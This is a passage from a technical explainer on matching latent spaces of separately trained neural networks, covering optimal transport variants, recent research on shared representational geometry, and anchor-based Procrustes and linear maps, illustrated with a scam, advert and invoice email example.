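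A whole cluster without a counterpart may land far from everything else, because its members mostly average over each other. The engineer could then treat a large distance to the nearest vector from B as a warning. But a group that blends gradually into its neighbours, as scams do into aggressive adverts, leaves no such gap.

### Optimal transport matches everything

Optimal transport matches the mass of one set of points to that of another at the lowest total cost, where a point's mass is its weight in the match. Matching point i of A with point j of B has a cost cᵢⱼ. The solution is a plan π, a table whose entry πᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that goes from i to j. The plan minimises the total cost Σ cᵢⱼπᵢⱼ, provided that each row of π adds up to the mass of its point in A and each column to the mass of its point in B. *Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Metric* (2024) describes this conservation of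 mass as central to the classical theory.

*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) imposes this condition to stop a few popular points from absorbing most of the matches. But the condition also means that a group without a counterpart must still be matched to something in the other space.

Suppose that out of every 100 vectors from A, 40 come from scams, 20 from adverts and 40 from invoices. Out of every 100 vectors from B, 60 come from adverts (group 1) and 40 from invoices (group 2), but nobody has labelled these groups. The costs per unit are as follows.

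| A's groups | To B's group 1 (60 adverts) | To B's group 2 (40 invoices) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 scams | 4 | 7 |
| 20 adverts | 1 | 6 |
| 40 invoices | 6 | 2 |

Scams are closer to adverts than to invoices, but the correct matches have much lower costs than any other. The full plan with the lowest cost still sends all 40 scams and all 20 adverts to group 1, and the 40 invoices to group 2, for a total of 40×4 + 20×1 + 40×2 = 260. Scams supply two thirds of group 1's mass, so if each group in B takes the label of its largest contributor, group 1 gets the label "online scams and fraudulent emails" even though it contains ordinary adverts.

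Making the totals equal does not prevent this. Duque and colleagues suggest rescaling the masses in MALI, their label-based method, so that both sides have the same total when the datasets have different numbers of points. In the example, both sides already total 100, and the problem arises because their compositions differ.

### Leaving some mass unmatched

Partial optimal transport moves only a fixed share s of the mass. Each row and column of the plan may add up to less than the mass available, and all entries add up to s. With s = 60%, the optimal plan matches the 20 adverts and the 40 invoices at a transport cost of 100 and leaves out the scams. Both groups in B get the right label. The plan also leaves 40 of B's adverts unmatched, even though A has adverts, because a point cannot send more mass than it has.

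Unbalanced optimal transport removes that limit. A group may send or receive more or less than its mass, but it pays a penalty for the difference. The penalty in Demetci, Santorella and colleagues (2022), in *SCOTv2*, a method for matching biological cells, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a group that has mass p and sends m, its usual form is

m ln(m/p) − m + p

This is zero when m = p and grows as the two move apart. A weight ρ multiplies the penalties on both sides. In the example, the ratio of scam mass to advert mass arriving in group 1 is 2e^(−3/ρ). The 2 comes from A having twice as many scams as adverts, and the 3 is the difference between their costs. Group 1 gets the false label when this ratio exceeds 1, which happens when ρ is above about 4.3.

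| Matching | Scams to group 1 | Adverts to group 1 | Invoices to group 2 | Group 1's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 20 | 40 | scams |
| Partial, s = 60% | 0 | 20 | 40 | adverts |
| Partial, s = 90% | 30 | 20 | 40 | scams |
| Unbalanced, ρ = 2 | 10.0 | 22.4 | 24.3 | adverts |
| Unbalanced, ρ = 10 | 31.0 | 20.9 | 36.2 | scams |

With ρ = 2, the 20 adverts send 22.4 units, because B has more adverts than A. The scams still send 10. Every group sends at least a little under this penalty, because its slope becomes infinite as m approaches zero. The engineer would therefore need a further cutoff to conclude that a group has no counterpart.

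### Matching without a shared cost

The example took the costs as given, but two latent spaces do not provide them. Gromov–Wasserstein matching does without them and compares only the distances inside each space. *Metric properties of partial and robust Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (2024) credits the idea to Mémoli. The plan minimises

Σ (D_A(i,k) − D_B(j,l))² πᵢⱼπₖₗ

over all i and k in A and all j and l in B, where D_A and D_B are the distances within each space. If i goes to j and k goes to l, the plan pays whenever i and k are closer together or further apart than j and l. The partial form has the same sum, but moves only a share s of the mass.

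The distances within each space may not determine the match. For example, three evenly spaced points in a row fit another such row equally well in either direction. *Keypoint-Guided Optimal Transport* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows a toy example with two classes in which Gromov–Wasserstein matching preserves the shape of the data but mismatches the samples completely. Gromov–Wasserstein matching is also harder to compute than ordinary optimal transport, because the problem is not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution.

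A partial Gromov–Wasserstein match can leave out the wrong group. Suppose each group of emails counts as one unit, and in A adverts and invoices are 5 apart, scams and invoices 6, and scams and adverts 3. B has only adverts and invoices, which are 6 apart. A partial match of two units can pair A's scams and invoices with B's two groups with zero mismatch, because the distances are equal. The correct match has a mismatch of 2, because the sum counts the difference between 5 and 6 in both orders. The method therefore drops A's adverts and gives the scam label to one of B's groups. Matching only one unit is even less informative, because the only distance left to compare is from a point to itself, so every possible pair has zero mismatch.

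A few anchors, which Gu and colleagues call keypoints, can help in two ways. A mask on the transport plan forces each keypoint to match its known partner. Every other point gets a profile of its relations to the keypoints in its own dataset, and the method penalizes matches between points with different profiles. Because this penalty is defined for every pair across the two spaces, the problem is a linear program again, as in ordinary optimal transport. The method also works with partial and unbalanced matching. In a toy test with a class that had no counterpart, partial optimal transport and partial Gromov–Wasserstein matching both moved that class by mistake, but the partial version of the keypoint method did not.

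Gu and colleagues also use the method to transfer a classifier between feature spaces that may come from different networks. They form each keypoint by pairing a labelled example in the target space with the average of its class in the source space. An engineer who has tags but no shared emails could form keypoints the same way.

But keypoints cannot lie inside a group that exists on only one side. A's scams would have a profile such as "near the advert keypoints, far from the invoice keypoints", and B's adverts would have a similar one. The scams would still match the adverts fairly well, so the result would still depend on how much mass the engineer chose to move.

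### Tests on cells and tissue

Biologists have developed these methods furthest. They often measure gene activity in one batch of cells and a different property in a second batch, so the two sets of measurements, like two latent spaces, share no coordinates. The batches may also contain different proportions of each cell type, and a rare type may be missing from one of them.

SCOT, the predecessor of SCOTv2, uses full Gromov–Wasserstein matching and measures distances along shortest paths in a nearest-neighbour graph. Pamona uses the partial form, and SCOTv2 uses the unbalanced form. Demetci and colleagues compared these methods on datasets in which both measurements came from the same cells, so they could remove cells from one side and know what was missing. One dataset, SNARE-seq, has 1,047 cells of four types. They scored each alignment by training a classifier on half of the aligned cells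 and measuring how accurately it predicted the cell types of the other half.

When Demetci and colleagues removed a cell type from the gene activity data and gave each method its best settings, SCOTv2 scored 0.786 on SNARE-seq and Pamona scored 0.62. On a second dataset, scGEM, they scored 0.542 and 0.538. Finding the best settings requires known cell types, which users with unlabelled data don't have. Demetci and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which SCOT and SCOTv2 selected their settings automatically without labels and Pamona used its defaults.

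| Data | SCOT (full) | Pamona (partial) | SCOTv2 (unbalanced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNARE-seq, complete | 0.852 | 0.554 | 0.826 |
| SNARE-seq, one type missing | 0.572 | 0.423 | 0.653 |
| SNARE-seq, two types reduced | 0.588 | 0.419 | 0.751 |
| scGEM, complete | 0.423 | 0.385 | 0.509 |
| scGEM, one type missing | 0.323 | 0.414 | 0.521 |
| scGEM, two types reduced | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.415 |

Full matching scored highest only on the complete SNARE-seq data. When one cell type was missing from that data, its accuracy fell by a third, while SCOTv2's fell by about a fifth. Pamona's low scores may be due more to its default settings than to partial matching. The score is also limited for this question because it measures how well an alignment keeps cells of one type together and does not directly check whether cells without a counterpart stayed unmatched.

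More recent software, *SCOT+* (Baker, Pham and colleagues, 2026), aligns the measured features as well as the cells, which is closer to what someone transferring feature labels would need.

Liu, Zeira and Raphael (2023) tested label transfer directly in *Partial alignment of multislice spatially resolved transcriptomics data*. They matched spots in neighbouring slices of tissue with a method called PASTE2. It minimises a combination of the difference in gene activity between matched spots and a Gromov–Wasserstein term for their positions in the slice. PASTE2 moves only a share s of the mass, while the earlier version, PASTE, moves all of it. To score a match, they copied each spot's label to its partner in the next slice and compared the copied labels with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance.

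In one pair of slices from a fruit fly embryo, the second slice had a stripe of cells that the first lacked. PASTE matched the stripe to unrelated spots and scored 0.29, while PASTE2 left it unmatched and scored 0.52. For another pair, PASTE2 raised the score from 0.39 to 0.49. These gains depended on measuring the same genes in both slices. Scores were consistently low in a simulation that used only spot positions. Two networks have no equivalent of a shared gene list, so anchors would have to fill that role.

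### How much mass to match

The engineer doesn't know in advance what share of A has a counterpart in B. In the three-group example, the matching cost is 1 per unit for the first 20 units, 2 for the next 40, and 4 for any more, so the jump from 2 to 4 suggests stopping at 60%. Stopping at 20% would leave B's invoices without a label, and going beyond 80% would give B's adverts a false one. In real data, the matching cost usually rises more smoothly, and there may be no clear jump.

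Liu and colleagues tested the effect of choosing s wrongly on two simulated slices that overlapped by half. PASTE2 aligned them correctly when s was below the true value but did worse when s was above it. They recommend guessing slightly too low, and they provide a heuristic for estimating s that often found the right overlap. The same advice suits concept labels, because someone can still label a feature in B that was left without one, whereas a false label looks the same as a correct one. But a very low s is risky when the match relies on internal distances alone, because almost any small match can then preserve those distances well.

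SCOTv2 chooses the settings, including ρ, that give the smallest Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the aligned datasets. This needs no labels, but in the scam and invoice example, the wrong match had the smallest distance.

An unmatched point may also have a counterpart that the method missed. In one pair of brain slices, PASTE2 left a curve of spots unmatched because their gene signal was weak. When it used microscope images as well as the gene signal, it matched those spots and the score rose from 0.34 to 0.46. In another pair, a dark stain on one image caused PASTE2 to miss the partners of a stripe of spots, and the score fell from 0.56 to 0.50. So if the method finds no partner in B for A's scam feature, the engineer cannot conclude that B has no such feature.

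The engineer can choose s or ρ by adapting an experiment from Demetci and colleagues. The first step is to delete from B the vectors of a concept that both datasets are known to contain, such as invoices, and run the match. A setting that matches A's invoices to another group is too permissive. The engineer then restores the vectors and checks that a setting that avoided this error matches the invoices correctly. Repeating this with several concepts gives a usable range, although a concept that closely resembles another, as scams resemble adverts, may need a stricter setting than invoices do.

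## Do separately trained networks share a geometry?

All these methods assume a shared geometry, meaning that two networks arrange the same inputs similarly, up to a simple transformation. Several papers in 2026 disputed how far this is true. Most compared vision networks with language models, which is a harder case than the engineer's two text models.

### From shared neighbours to a shared arrangement

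Take n inputs that have gone through both networks. The least the networks can share is who is near whom. For each input i, let N_A(i) be its k nearest neighbours in A and N_B(i) its k nearest neighbours in B. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

It is 1 if every pair of lists agrees, and about k/(n − 1) if the two networks are unrelated.

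Agreement on distances is a stronger condition than agreement on neighbours, because two networks can give an input the same neighbours at different distances. If all the distances agree, a shift and a rotation or reflection map one set of points exactly onto the other.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar the whole arrangements are. Subtract the average activation in each network, then let K_A be the table of dot products between all pairs of activations in A, and K_B the same table for B. Then

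CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / √(Σ K_A(i,j)² × Σ K_B(i,j)²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a change of overall scale.

Suppose both latent spaces have a single dimension, and six emails have these positions:

| | Scams | Adverts | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| B | 10, 11 | 0, 1 | 20, 21 |

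In both networks, the nearest neighbour of each email is the other email in its group, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1. But scams and invoices are about 20 apart in A and 10 apart in B. In one dimension, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions, which is only 0.25 here.

Alignment methods give different results on these emails. A joint Laplacian built from nearest neighbours starts with the same graph in both networks, so one anchor per group is enough to match the groups. Gromov–Wasserstein matching finds a perfect fit between A's adverts and B's scams, because each is the middle group in its network. A Procrustes map can only shift and flip in one dimension, so it puts A's scams on top of B's adverts even if all six emails are anchors.

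### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, for different goals and on different kinds of input. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

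Huh and colleagues also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world. A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot products in certain contrastive learners reflect how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict. If every picture and every sentence captured an event completely, these frequencies would be the same for pictures and sentences, and so would the distances in the two networks. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, real captions leave things out, and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph.

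Huh and colleagues tested only the weaker kind of agreement, shared neighbours. They compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, using each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours, and found that models that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision networks and the captions through language models. For each pair of networks, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks, but the top score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They left open whether 0.16 means poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

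CKA showed only a very weak trend in their early tests. They preferred mKNN partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Gromov–Wasserstein matching and Procrustes maps do depend on such similarities, because they use distant points as well as near ones. There is still no consensus on what networks would be converging to, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

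### How much of the similarity is chance?

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks score higher partly for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

One reason is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. Random points in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other, so their table of dot products has large entries on the diagonal, where each point is multiplied by itself, and small entries elsewhere, and any two such tables look alike. For two unrelated clouds of n random points in d dimensions, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 points, that is 0.2 in 256 dimensions, 0.5 in 1,024 and 0.8 in 4,096. The chance level of mKNN does not depend on width.

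Depth is the other reason. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of ten.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation calibration:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
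3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 500 times.
4. Sort the 500 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 476th of the 501 as the threshold τ. About 5% of the scores lie above it.
5. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

With a threshold of 0.50, a real score of 0.60 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling breaks the link between images and captions but leaves each network's geometry, width and depth unchanged, so any similarity that remains cannot come from the inputs.

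They applied this to the 204 pairs formed by 12 language models and 17 vision networks, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as before. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. The Procrustes figures come from 48 of the pairs.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, corrected for sample bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
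| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After calibration, global similarity grew less with ability, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close points, and for most pairs of networks the agreement was no greater than chance. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which points are neighbours but not on how close the neighbours are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. But the test of close distances may be weak, because the uncalibrated scores were near 1 for all networks, which suggests that hardly any two inputs were close enough to count.

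### Does the global arrangement converge too?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN looks at nearby points and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at all points and uses exact values. To separate the two, the paper adds a measure that covers all points but ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by the two networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n points with the smallest total length.

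They used the same number and types of networks, 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and the same calibration. The overlap between trees was above chance in all 204 pairs of networks and generally grew with model size. They concluded that networks converge on a global structure of relations as well as on local neighbourhoods.

They then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. After rescaling each network's distances, a link with lengths a and b counts as exp(−|ln(a/b)|/τ), where τ is now a tolerance. The neighbour score kept 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and only 6% at τ = 0.01. The tree score fell almost identically, and both scores grew less with model size at smaller τ. Even modest differences in length lower the score sharply. If every shared link differed in length by 10%, the score would keep 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.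 The distances between shared neighbours may therefore be roughly similar, though rarely equal to within a percent or two.

The tree score may also be less global than it seems. Across the 204 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this is because a minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. In 136 pairs of vision and language networks, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, also matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models.

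Their other criticism is that the calibration threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the pair with the best real match. Suppose a small language model's best match with a vision network scores 0.60. Chance would give 0.40 at those layers but 0.50 at another pair with more effective dimensions, so the calibrated score is about (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A larger model's best match scores 0.70, and chance still gives 0.40 there but 0.65 elsewhere. Its calibrated score is about 0.14, lower than the small model's, even though its best match is further above chance.

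Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the correlation within each family between model size and the highest CKA score over all layers.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the real scores grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. So calibration could have hidden real global convergence in the February results.

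This does not show that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it still reversed to −0.88. They also found that a bias-corrected CKA, whose chance level is zero, kept nearly the same trend after calibration, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that the trend of a similar measure vanished. One possible reason is that the February figures compare all language models together, not only models within one family.

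Preprocessing can also reverse a trend. The usual procedure clips extreme values before scaling each activation to length one. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. Even the growth in shared neighbours, which is part of both the Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses, can therefore depend on whether extreme values are clipped.

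### Beating chance and matching points

An engineer with two existing networks cares more about whether those two are similar enough to match than about whether larger models are more alike. A similarity score can be far above chance and still be too low to match them.

Suppose 1,000 emails fall into ten topics of 100, and two networks agree on the topic of every email but on nothing else. In each network, an email's ten nearest neighbours are a random ten of the 99 others in its topic, so mKNN is about 0.10, ten times the chance level. A permutation test would find this highly significant, but the engineer would still have to guess among 100 candidates to find a particular email's counterpart.

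With a million emails in the same ten topics, mKNN with k = 10 falls to 0.0001. If k is always 1% of the emails, the overlap stays at 0.10. When the overlap falls as the dataset grows with k fixed, but holds steady if k grows in proportion, that is a sign that the two networks share broad groups but not finer detail.

In April 2026, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues reported a milder version of this pattern in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They compared the vision network DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a three-billion-parameter language model. With k = 10, mKNN was 0.135 on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and 0.008 on 15 million web pairs, whereas it was stable when k was 1% of the data. A score of 0.008 is more than ten thousand times chance for that many points, but it means that fewer than one neighbour in a hundred agrees. In the examples they inspected, most matches that remained in the larger collections were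 near-duplicates.

Shi and colleagues reply that a point's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger dataset, so keeping k at ten makes the test stricter, which explains at least part of the fall. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test becomes stricter, but they see the result as evidence against a shared representation. The stricter test is the relevant one for matching individual points, because a method that has to find one email among a million must distinguish it from very similar emails.

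Networks that process the same kind of input overlap much more. In the larger collections, Koepke and colleagues found overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA or two vision networks. Shi and colleagues measured mKNN on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs, using captions for the language models. Each doubling of the set reduced the overlap by about a third for a vision network and a language model, by about 14% for two vision networks, and by less than 1% for two copies of a Pythia model trained from different random seeds. The engineer's two text models probably fall in the upper part of this range, depending on how much their training data and architecture differ.

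Koepke and colleagues also examined what images and text share, using photographs from 1,000 classes and captions of up to 500 words. They compared CKA with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all the pairwise distances in each network and correlates the two rankings. CKA between a vision network and a language network was 83–92% as high as between two vision networks, but RSA was only 51–58% as high. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions in each space, and fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker ones. CKA gives most weight to the strongest directions, so it can be high even if the finer arrangement differs. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100–250 words, so missing details in the captions do not explain the gap.

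### What each method can rely on

Joint Laplacians have the best support because they need only shared neighbours. But when one network is trained on images and the other on text, more than 80% of the links in A's neighbour graph may have no counterpart in B's. The alignment may then find the right broad group without separating scams from adverts. Two language models could share about half of their links, which would give the method many more shared links to use. Using more neighbours per point makes the overlap less sensitive to the size of the dataset but makes the match less precise.

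Gromov–Wasserstein matching needs distances to be similar in both networks, even between unrelated inputs, and the evidence for this is weaker. Rescaling the distances first is unlikely to help. Shi and colleagues tried to convert one network's squared distances into the other's. After they fitted a straight line, the best increasing curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. The networks therefore differ in which distances are larger, not just in how much larger they are.

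A Procrustes map works only if the two networks share the whole arrangement of inputs. The strongest directions in vision and language models agree fairly well, so a rotation may match broad groups but misplace individual inputs. If the scam feature is a weaker direction in A, a high CKA is only weak evidence that the rotation will map it to the right place in B.

A low CKA is also inconclusive, because an affine map can stretch and shear a space as well as rotate it. Shi and colleagues showed this with linear autoencoders, which have no non-linear step. In theory, any two that reach the lowest error on the same data differ only by an invertible linear map. But when Shi and colleagues trained pairs by plain gradient descent in the limit of unlimited data, none of the 500 pairs had a CKA of 0.99 or more. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs trained on separate samples of at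 least 4,096 examples reliably reached that level. This fits Theiss and colleagues' earlier finding that choosing the smallest weights can restore a unique geometry. With enough anchors, an engineer could find an affine map that exactly aligns the pairs trained without the penalty, which a rotation could not fully align.

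## How is a map between two networks computed from anchors alone?

With enough anchors, the engineer can skip the neighbour graphs and fit a single map that converts any vector or direction in A's space into one in B's. The main choice is how flexible to make the map.

### Finding the best rotation

Let xᵢ be A's vector for anchor i and yᵢ be B's vector for the same email. Assume for now that both spaces have the same number of dimensions and are centred on zero. The Procrustes map is the orthogonal matrix R, meaning a rotation or reflection, that minimises

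Σ ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖² = Σ ‖xᵢ‖² + Σ ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 Σ yᵢ′Rxᵢ

Rotating a vector does not change its length, so only the last term depends on R, and the best R makes Σ yᵢ′Rxᵢ as large as possible. This sum equals tr(R′M), where

M = Σ yᵢxᵢ′

The entry of M in row j and column k is large when B's coordinate j and A's coordinate k rise and fall together across the anchors. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as M = USV′, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. Substituting this gives tr(R′M) = tr(ZS), where Z = V′R′U. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity. The solution is therefore

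R = UV′

Take four anchors in two dimensions:

| Email | Vector in A | Vector in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (9, 12) |
| 2 | (−10, 0) | (−9, −12) |
| 3 | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| 4 | (0, −5) | (4, −3) |

Here M = [180, −40; 240, 30]. Its columns are perpendicular, with lengths 300 and 50, so these are the singular values. V is the identity, and dividing each column by its length gives

R = U = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

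This is a rotation of about 53 degrees. It sends (0, 5) exactly to (−4, 3), but it sends (10, 0) to (6, 8), which is 5 away from the correct (9, 12). The error arises because B stretches that direction by a factor of 1.5, which no rotation can reproduce.

### Centring, scaling and unequal sizes

Real activations are rarely centred on zero, so the map needs a shift as well as R. For any R, the best shift makes the average of A's anchors land on the average of B's. The engineer can therefore subtract each network's anchor average, solve for R, and add B's average back to the mapped activations.

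Activations in one network may also be larger overall than in the other, which a single scale factor can adjust for. The best factor is the sum of the singular values divided by Σ‖xᵢ‖². In the example this is 350/250 = 1.4, which reduces the total squared error from 50 to 10. Emails 1 and 2 are now off by 1 instead of 5, but emails 3 and 4, which matched exactly before, are now off by 2.

Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, scale each coordinate separately to mean zero and variance one across the anchors. They rotate the scaled vectors and then undo B's scaling. The complete map can therefore stretch the space along either network's coordinate axes as well as rotate it.

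If A has 2,000 dimensions and B has 4,000, Maiorca and colleagues add 2,000 zeros to each of A's vectors. The rotation then places A's whole space on a 2,000-dimensional subspace of B's. A map from B to A has to discard half of B's dimensions, along with any feature that lies in them.

### Letting the map stretch

A linear map T can be any matrix, and an affine map adds a shift. After centring, least squares gives

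T = M(X′X)⁻¹

where X has one row for each of A's anchor vectors. In the example, X′X is diagonal with entries 200 and 50, so T = [0.9, −0.8; 1.2, 0.6], which fits all four anchors exactly. If the stretch is real, T is the better map. If B's vectors for emails 1 and 2 were unusually long by accident, T will apply the accident to every later email.

The risk of fitting noise is greatest in directions where the anchors barely vary. Suppose A's anchors differ by only 0.1 along some direction, and B's vectors contain noise of size 1. Least squares may then map a step of 0.1 in A to a step of 1 in B, stretching that direction tenfold. A rotation avoids this because it preserves all lengths.

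Ridge regression limits the damage by penalising large entries in T:

T = M(X′X + λI)⁻¹

With λ = 50, the stretch in the first direction falls from 1.5 to 1.2, but the second direction, which needed no correction, shrinks from 1 to 0.5. This happens because ridge regression pulls the map towards zero. The engineer can pull it towards the Procrustes map instead by penalising ‖T − R‖², which gives

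T = (M + λR)(X′X + λI)⁻¹

The map now stretches one direction by a factor of 1.4, which keeps most of the real stretch, and does not stretch the other.

None of these formulas can supply information that the anchors lack. If the scam direction lies mostly outside the space that the anchors span, a Procrustes map still sends it to a full-length vector in B, but that vector's direction depends largely on arbitrary choices in the software. The least-squares solution with the smallest entries sends it almost to zero, which is more useful because it shows the engineer that the anchors contain little information about scams.

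### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoided fitting a map at all. They replaced each vector x by its cosine similarities to k anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ))

where cos(x, a) = x′a / (‖x‖‖a‖). If B's space is a rotated copy of A's, then (Rx)′(Ra) = x′R′Ra = x′a, and the lengths stay the same too, so both networks give an email the same k numbers. Multiplying a whole space by a constant has no effect either, because the constant cancels. The two networks can even have different numbers of dimensions, since r(x) always has k entries.

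A shift does change the result. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every coordinate raises it to 0.995. Moschella and colleagues therefore rely on the networks' normalisation to keep the spaces centred.

Stretching an axis also changes a point's cosines with the anchors. In A, the point (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If B stretches the first axis threefold, the point becomes (3, 1), and its cosines become 0.95 and 0.32. If the first anchor is a scam email and the second is an invoice, an email that is equally similar to both in A is much more similar to the scam in B.

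In an early test, Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different text, using 300 anchors and about 20,000 shared words. Nearly every word's closest match in the other set was the word itself. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. But a word's ten nearest neighbours in the two sets overlapped by only about half.

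Most of their other experiments used stitching, which feeds the output of one network's encoder into a decoder or classifier trained with another encoder. For autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, stitching gave an average reconstruction error of 100.6 without alignment and 8.2 with relative representations. An encoder and decoder trained together had an average error of 2.8.

They also trained a classifier to tell good ratings from bad ones using English product reviews, then gave it reviews in other languages, each encoded by a language model for that language. The anchors were English reviews paired with machine translations. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90 for English, 83 for Spanish, 78 for French and 66 for Japanese. Anchors from parallel Wikipedia sentences worked almost as well for Spanish, at 79, and slightly better for Japanese.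 Anchors therefore do not have to come from the same kind of text as the task, which matters to an engineer who cannot share the original emails.

Finer distinctions transferred less well. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photograph, a classifier trained with one vision transformer scored 79 with that transformer, 48 with a smaller vision transformer, and 31 with RexNet, a convolutional network.

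### Translating directly

Relative representations need a decoder trained on them, so a classifier trained on B's ordinary vectors will not work on a list of cosines. Maiorca and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a map directly from one space to the other, using about as many anchors as dimensions.

The table compares several kinds of map on pretrained image and text encoders, giving the mean accuracy over all combinations of encoder and classifier. TREC contains questions sorted by type, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries sorted by topic. The linear map is fitted by least squares, and the affine map by gradient descent, which improves the map in small steps.

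| Data | Own encoder | Relative | Procrustes | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The most restricted map and the least restricted one, the affine map, both did well, while the linear map between them did worse. Maiorca and colleagues took this as evidence that the true relation is mostly a rotation. But a linear map can rotate and stretch a space as freely as an affine map, which only adds a shift, and the shift should matter little after centring. The gap between the linear and affine maps therefore probably comes from how they were fitted. If gradient descent stops early, it tends to leave directions with little variation nearly untouched, much as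 ridge regression would, whereas least squares fits them completely, including the noise.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis that revisits this work, reports that on CIFAR-100 the Procrustes map has the highest median accuracy from about 300 anchors onwards. The accuracy of the linear map drops sharply at around 700 to 800 anchors and then recovers. Base-size vision transformers have 768 dimensions, so the drop comes where the number of anchors roughly equals the number of dimensions. At that point, least squares has just enough freedom to fit all the noise.

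Another variant replaced the least-squares map T with the nearest rotation, and its score fell to 0.57 on TREC and 0.81 on MNIST. This replacement sets every stretch in T to 1, even in directions that the anchors barely cover, where T is mostly noise. The ordinary Procrustes map starts from M, in which those directions have little weight.

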